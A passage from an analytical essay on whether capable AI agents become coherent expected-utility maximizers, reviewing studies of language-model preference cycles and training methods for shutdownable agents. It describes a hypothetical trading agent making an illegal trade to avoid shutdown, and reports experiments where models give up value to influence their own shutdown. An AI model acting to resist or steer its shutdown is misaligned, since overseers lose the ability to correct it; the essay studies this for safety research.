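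Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to avoid both this timidity and its opposite. Suppose an agent is certain to get one good year of life, and is repeatedly offered an exchange that multiplies the number of years by ten but reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each exchange looks attractive. After 50,000 of them, the agent has about one chance in five billion trillion of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise dies at once. To prefer the original year to this gamble, the agent must either give up transitivity or refuse some exchange, turning down an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk.

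Timidity seems the easiest of these to accept, at least for an agent that wants to avoid being money-pumped. It puts a ceiling on utility, but this restricts what the agent wants less than it may seem to. The agent can still prefer more paperclips to fewer, without end, because a bounded utility function can represent any ranking of outcomes that an unbounded one can. However, it can't count every extra paperclip equally when it weighs risks. This seriously restricts someone who thinks that each extra happy life always adds the same value, but it doesn't favour happy lives over paperclips.

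### Does coherence make an agent dangerous?

People who predict that advanced agents will maximize expected utility often also predict that they will gather resources and resist shutdown. Shah thinks coherence doesn't imply such behavior without further assumptions about the world or the agent's utility function.

In 2026 a writer on an AI safety forum made the point with agents that would be more useful than a twitching robot. The writer starts with a trading program whose only goal is profit, then builds a second agent with the following utilities.

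| What the profit-seeker would do | What scores 1 for the second agent | What scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a legal trade | Making the same trade | Anything else |
| Make an illegal trade | Making no trade | Anything else |

The second agent trades just as well as the first wherever the law allows, and its preferences are just as coherent. It passes up some profit, but profit isn't what it cares about. An agent with preferences over histories could similarly refuse to ever be the first to break an agreement. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without distracting its opponent or tampering with the board.

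A utility function that concerns actions can still give an agent a reason to protect itself. If the second agent earns points for good behaviour and adds them up over its lifetime, it has a reason to stay in operation, and might make one illegal trade to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of a hundred later points. It would not have this reason if it lost a point for each forbidden action and earned none for good behaviour.

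Some of Shah's critics think coherence has more to do with goals than he allows. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for a tendency toward goal-directed behavior, not a logical guarantee of it. How far this tendency goes presumably depends on what the agent already cares about. A robot that wants only to twitch will just get better at twitching as its preferences become more coherent, whereas a system that already wants certain results will get more of them.

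Bales suggests that the goals to worry about are broad in scope. For example, a utility function might give one unit for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, with no limit on the number of games. An agent with that goal has a reason to survive and acquire resources, unlike a program concerned only with its next legal move. Capping the agent's utility wouldn't necessarily make it safe, because it could still gain a little from winning extra games or from becoming more certain that it had won the earlier ones.

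Defenders of the original prediction can reply that agents with broad goals and no preferences about their own actions will be easier to build and will outcompete other agents. That could be true even though the axioms favour neither kind. For example, a developer can measure a trading program's profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether one of its trades was legal.

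## Will capable systems in fact come to meet these requirements?

An agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with loses money, whether or not it is irrational. Its designers may notice and correct it, or a competitor's less wasteful agent may replace it. Capable systems could therefore come to satisfy the axioms even if rationality doesn't require them to. Whether this happens depends on how strong these pressures are. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how coherent existing systems are.

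### Pressure to stop wasting things

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* that enough optimization will make an agent appear coherent, even if nobody aims at coherence for its own sake. A programmer who sees an AI spend $150 on taxis and end up where it started will want to fix that, and a training process that rewards results will favour behaviour that avoids the waste. After enough corrections, the only losses left should be those too small or too difficult to be worth removing.

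The conclusion is only that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence in advance, because the agent could easily eliminate anything simple enough for them to foresee. This is weaker than the claim that advanced agents are coherent, and smaller violations will remain. Suppose someone asks an agent how probable a theorem is, and it answers 30%. They then ask about the theorem together with a lemma, and it answers 60%, because the lemma has suggested a proof. The agent has given two claims together a higher probability than it gave one of them alone. It could have avoided this only by thinking of every useful lemma unprompted.

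Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. Some violations may never harm the agent. A training process might produce great ability without removing a particular kind of incoherence, or people might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and preventing it from modifying itself. He estimated a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone strong, general optimization.

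Grace (2021) claims only that there is some pressure toward coherence, and describes three ways it could act: an agent may have reason to reform itself, its makers may have reason to reform it, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Under such pressure, someone willing to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a taste for some strange sequence of trades.

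According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the problem, faces a large enough chance of loss to prioritize fixing it, regards the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its preferences. The pressure to reform may often be too weak to matter.

Wei Dai has suggested several ways in which optimization could leave an agent incoherent. Training can't cover every situation, so an agent may behave coherently only in familiar ones. Training on a broad enough range might instead produce an explicit utility maximizer that keeps maximizing in new situations, where nobody can predict what it will prefer. Designers may also make a system limit its use of computation, as Eric Drexler has proposed for safety, and such a system will often do better to accept a loss than to work out how to avoid it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the first developer to drop this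 limit would gain an advantage.

Designers might even want incoherence. Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI could deal with moral uncertainty by picking a moral theory at random for each decision. Someone who doesn't know how to combine the theories might prefer this to a coherent system with the wrong values. But this arrangement may not last, because while acting on one theory, the system could rewrite itself to favour that theory.

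### Is it worth becoming unexploitable?

Bales accepts that optimization will probably make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but doubts it will make them fully immune. Immunity has drawbacks, and he thinks its benefits are smaller than they seem.

A would-be exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. If an agent has circular preferences over some rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Even preferences that satisfy every axiom don't protect an agent from the most common ways of taking advantage of people. Fraudsters give their victims false information, employers use economic power, and armies use force. An adversary who can't use a money pump may use one of these methods instead.

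The first of these obstacles seems smaller for some AI systems than Bales suggests. A company may sell millions of customers access to the same model. Each customer can question it as often as they like, and a weakness that one finds is likely to exist in every copy. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of a system's source code, but leaves open how much this would matter.

One drawback of removing cycles from a system's preferences is that the work could have gone into making it better at finance, which might save it more money. Another is that a system that shapes its successor may dislike what a coherent successor would buy, as the discussion of repairing a cycle showed.

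Computation may be another obstacle. A fine-grained description of the world quickly becomes unmanageable, since fifty yes-or-no facts already allow about a thousand trillion combinations. Bales cites Iris van Rooij, Peter Bossaerts and their colleagues, who argue that even behaving *as if* one were maximizing expected utility over such a description is intractable. An agent whose choices always matched a maximizer's would have solved the intractable problem, whatever its internal process.

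Bales doesn't regard this as decisive. An agent can use a coarser description, approximate the best choice, or behave like a maximizer only in the situations it is likely to meet. These shortcuts make the problem easier but leave the agent somewhat less coherent.

He also points to institutions that survive fierce competition without being coherent. Suppose a company's three directors vote on three plans.

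| Vote | In favour | Against | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Alice, Bob | Carol | X |
| Y or Z | Bob, Carol | Alice | Y |
| Z or X | Carol, Alice | Bob | Z |

A board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each director's ranking is transitive. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the cycles do little damage or because voting has other benefits. Democracies can have a similar problem when successive governments reverse one another's choices.

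The example may show more about how to manage circular preferences than about how they can be exploited. Outsiders usually can't make a board vote on one swap after another, and a chair can refuse to reopen a settled question. A board that refuses in this way has bound itself, much as an agent with circular preferences might. This still supports Bales's main point that competition can remove the losses without changing the preferences.

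Bales predicts only that concern about exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving like expected utility maximizers, mostly in common situations and in those where exploitation is a serious risk. Without evidence about particular systems, the argument doesn't seem to support a much stronger prediction.

### Does intelligence make agents less coherent?

Humans violate the axioms in many ways, but researchers have found that many other animals satisfy them at least approximately. Bales suggests that intelligence might explain the difference. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which gives it more opportunities to violate the axioms.

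Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, went further in 2023 with the "hot mess" hypothesis, that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent. His evidence included a survey asking people to judge various entities. Critics accepted many of the judgments, such as that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. But they objected that the questions mixed different notions of coherence.

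*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) replaces the survey with a measurement. It divides a system's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

On a multiple-choice test, a system that keeps picking the same wrong answer has high bias, and one whose answers change from one attempt to the next has high variance. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of error due to variance. High bias would look like a system steadily pursuing a wrong goal, while high variance would look more like a series of industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger.

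Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even as a system becomes less erratic. Suppose one model has squared bias of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and its successor has 0.02 and 0.04. Error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 67%, although the successor's variance is less than half as large. The measure also compares a system's answers with the ones the testers wanted. It bears on whether future failures will look like misdirected effort or like accidents, but it doesn't test transitivity or any other axiom.

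### The first large measurement of preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to test the axioms on language models, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which state each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

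They then fitted a utility function to the results, giving each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of two curves, and $s^2$ is the sum of their variances, then the chance of choosing the outcome with the higher centre depends only on $d/s$. It is 50% when the centres coincide and about 84% when $d = s$. The fit improved as models grew, and preferences became more transitive. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from a model answering by coin toss.

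This striking result seems to support the predicted pressure, since nobody had trained these models to have consistent views on subjects such as parrots. But a low average is less reassuring against a trader looking for a money pump, who needs only one cycle. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would still leave about 200,000 cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that larger models were more "complete", meaning more decisive and more consistent across different wordings. This differs from completeness in the sense of the axiom, because the questions force a choice, and an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album can still choose firmly between them every time. Detecting a gap requires something like the dollar test.

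Larger models also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Models could still show the Allais pattern even if the average error was small, because the pattern appears only in particular pairs of gambles. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

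GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models' choices better than those of smaller models. If an agent always measures delays from the current date, discounting this way makes it dynamically inconsistent. But the experiment tested only delays from a single moment, so it doesn't show whether a model would change its choice as a payment drew near.

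### Averages can hide cycles

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Combining answers over both orders removes this bias, but it can also make a model's preferences look coherent when they aren't. Suppose a model chooses as follows.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in one order | 90% | 90% | 60% | Cycle |
| Options in the other order | 40% | 40% | 10% | Cycle in the opposite direction |
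| Average | 65% | 65% | 35% | A, then B, then C |

The model's choices are circular in both orders, yet the averages form a perfect ranking.

Something like this happens with moral judgments. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, at six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders. This gave twelve sets of choices per model, sixty in all. The researchers read the probability of each choice from the model's first word of output.

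In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the majority choice on every pair. Chance would produce far fewer, since random majorities over seven items form a ranking about once in 400 tries. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the options also changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, the principle whose violation Grok had judged worst fell to second from the bottom. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity and order, the rankings for four of the five models were tidy and very similar. The average rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok did not match the ranking from any of the sets that were averaged.

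Preferences that change with severity aren't necessarily at fault, because a small betrayal may be worse than a small injury even if a great betrayal isn't worse than a great injury. It is harder to excuse preferences that change with the order of presentation. But Wasson and colleagues tested every model without letting it reason first, and models that reason before answering sometimes reach different conclusions.

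In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that one model may contain several coherent rankings. They gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, every pair of items from lists of fifty. The questions concerned jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom to sacrifice when a car is out of control.

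If a model's choices came from one ranking plus random noise, and it picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition too often for noise to explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

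A mixture of rankings, in which the model draws one ranking for each answer, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was about two and a half for the human data.

Wasson and colleagues tested a similar idea and found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of transitive rankings. Both findings can be right, because Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking, which it can do without being an accurate description.

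If the mixture is real, a different ranking decides each time, so the model could accept three swaps that no single ranking would approve together. That would make it easier to exploit than the committee Wentworth once had in mind, in which every member has a veto.

### When an improvement makes an option less attractive

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes shows much, because coherent values should also extend to new cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and varied one feature of each to write seven versions, from least to most attractive. They discarded versions whose order was doubtful, leaving 100 of these "ladders", and compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

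When options are ranked from worst to best, a model should choose a better option over a given rival at least as often as it chooses a worse one over that rival. On average, this held across the whole ranking for only 59.5% of the pairings of a ranking with a rival.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
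| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but not GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since Mini beat the full model in both columns. The failures weren't due to confusion about which rung was better, since the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time when asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly.

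A model fails this standard if its score drops even slightly, for example from 10 picks out of 20 on the fourth rung to 9 on the fifth. But a model that rejects every rung still passes, because its score never falls. Opus 4.6's choices changed very little from rung to rung, which may explain part of its lead.

Ajayi and colleagues describe the failures as intransitive preferences. If a model picks the fourth rung over a rival, prefers the fifth rung to the fourth, and then picks the rival over the fifth, its choices form a cycle. But a forced choice need not express a preference. A model with a preferential gap between the rival and both rungs would still have to choose each time, and a change in wording might lead it to pick the rival in one comparison and the rung in the other. The scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, roughly where one would expect gaps, and highest for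 outcomes about life and species, where one wouldn't. However, a model that had no values on those subjects and was only sensitive to phrasing might produce the same results. Offering the same options in different combinations, as in the earlier example with the egg and the album, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The ladders also suggest why *Utility Engineering* found so few cycles. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will often differ greatly in appeal, so even a rough sense of value is enough to rank them. Neighbouring rungs differ much less, and a money pump that charges a penny a swap also depends on small differences.

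### Choices with something at stake

When a model makes a hypothetical choice, such as saying it would prefer a parrot, it never receives what it chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made models carry out the tasks they chose. They had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between pairs of questions to answer and between pairs of professional tasks to begin.

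More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices of question, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that habitually picked the option in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the result for professional tasks could easily be due to chance.

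Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include the biased models, arguing that these models' choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for assessing the risk of exploitation, since a trader can decide which option to put first, but less so for measuring preferences, because a model that always picks the first option has shown no preference between the tasks.

The same experiments give better evidence of preferences where the models' choices depended on what the tasks involved. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when the outputs were the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These look like stable dispositions, although it isn't clear that doing a task burdens a model the way it burdens a person.

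Choices about money are easier to interpret. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.000 for four models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Every model passed the test of avoiding an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative.

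Another of their measures, which they called "completeness", records only whether the model answers with one of the permitted letters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other words, which has nothing to do with whether it can rank the investments.

The models were weak at ignoring irrelevant information. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the first two changed how strongly models favoured one of those two over the other. Most models also leaned heavily towards one label when both investments were identical. Buchanan and Foster consider that harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But they averaged out the effect of position before scoring models on transitivity and on avoiding worse investments. The models' high scores therefore don't rule out that a trader could sell a model something slightly worse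 by listing it in the favoured place.

### The model or the conversation?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no improvement can entirely remove preference cycles from systems that work by predicting the next word. Such a system picks the words most likely to follow the prompt, or draws words at random according to their probabilities, instead of picking the action with the highest expected value, and probabilities don't behave like values.

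Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to claim A, a 40% chance to claim B, and no chance to both being true. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will answer "no" to A, "no" to B, and "yes" to "A or B". Its choices can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose it gives equal probability to three rankings of its options.

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
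| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | A | B | C |

Each of the most likely answers has a probability of two-thirds, and together they form a cycle. This has the same structure as the company board example, with possible rankings in place of directors.

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities for different sentences fit together according to the sentences' meanings, and that the model remains uncertain about which option is preferable. A model that gave one ranking a probability of 99% would rarely produce a cycle. So the argument is compatible with the near-perfect scores on investments. It gives more support to the claim that such systems can be exploited than to the claim that they often will be.

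Goldstein also notes that the argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model can see its earlier choices and stick to them, so there may be an agent that exists only for that conversation, even if the underlying model isn't an agent.

This affects how to interpret the measurements. *Utility Engineering* sampled its answers independently, and Buchanan and Foster began a new session for every question. This tests well whether a model brings the same preferences to each conversation. But a trader would normally make a series of offers within one conversation, to an agent that could remember them. A system whose preferences appear cyclic across sessions might refuse to complete the cycle of trades once it saw where they were leading. A system with no cyclic preferences might also reason its way into a bad series of trades. To find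 out, someone would have to announce the offers and let the system trade.

Separate sessions are a weakness for a system that runs as many copies at once. If the copies have no record of each other's trades, a trader could buy from one and sell to another at a higher price, and their owner would bear the loss.

### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley's shutdown proposal requires an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths, so it goes against the pressure towards completeness. Researchers have tried to produce such an agent in a series of experiments.

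The method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, pays an agent less when it keeps choosing lives of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent plays two rounds and can earn 1 in each by doing its task well. If it picks the same length both times, it loses a tenth of the second reward. Suppose it can't remember the first round and picks the short life with probability $p$. Its expected total is

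$$2 - 0.1\,[\,p^2 + (1-p)^2\,],$$

which is highest when $p$ is one half. The agent does best by choosing its length at random and then working as well as it can.

Researchers score the results for *usefulness*, meaning how well the agent pursues its goal given the length of its life, and *neutrality*, meaning how evenly it spreads its choices. Thorstad gives the formula for neutrality:

$$-\sum_{l} P(l)\log_2 P(l),$$

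where $P(l)$ is the probability of a life of length $l$. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to move around small grids, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The grid agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm, so the gaps in their preferences didn't reduce their performance.

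*Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested language models on a kind of choice they hadn't trained on, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown would occur.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

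The change is large and carried over to a new situation, as the proposal requires. But an agent with no preference about how long it lives should never give anything up to change that, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time.

It is also unclear whether the training produced preferential gaps. An agent that is exactly indifferent between two lengths may choose at random too, and so may an agent that has learned that varying its choices earns more reward. In the two-round example, an agent with complete preferences over total reward would mix its choices for that reason alone. The dollar test would also help distinguish these agents from one with a gap. If one length became slightly more rewarding, these two agents would shift towards it, but an agent with a gap might go on choosing as before.

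For shutdown, how the agent behaves under such changes matters more than how it is classified. These experiments show that designers can use an ordinary training method to push agents away from complete preferences and, in small systems, get much of what they want. A more capable system would face the same pressure from its training, plus any pressure from its other tasks, where running for longer usually means more reward.
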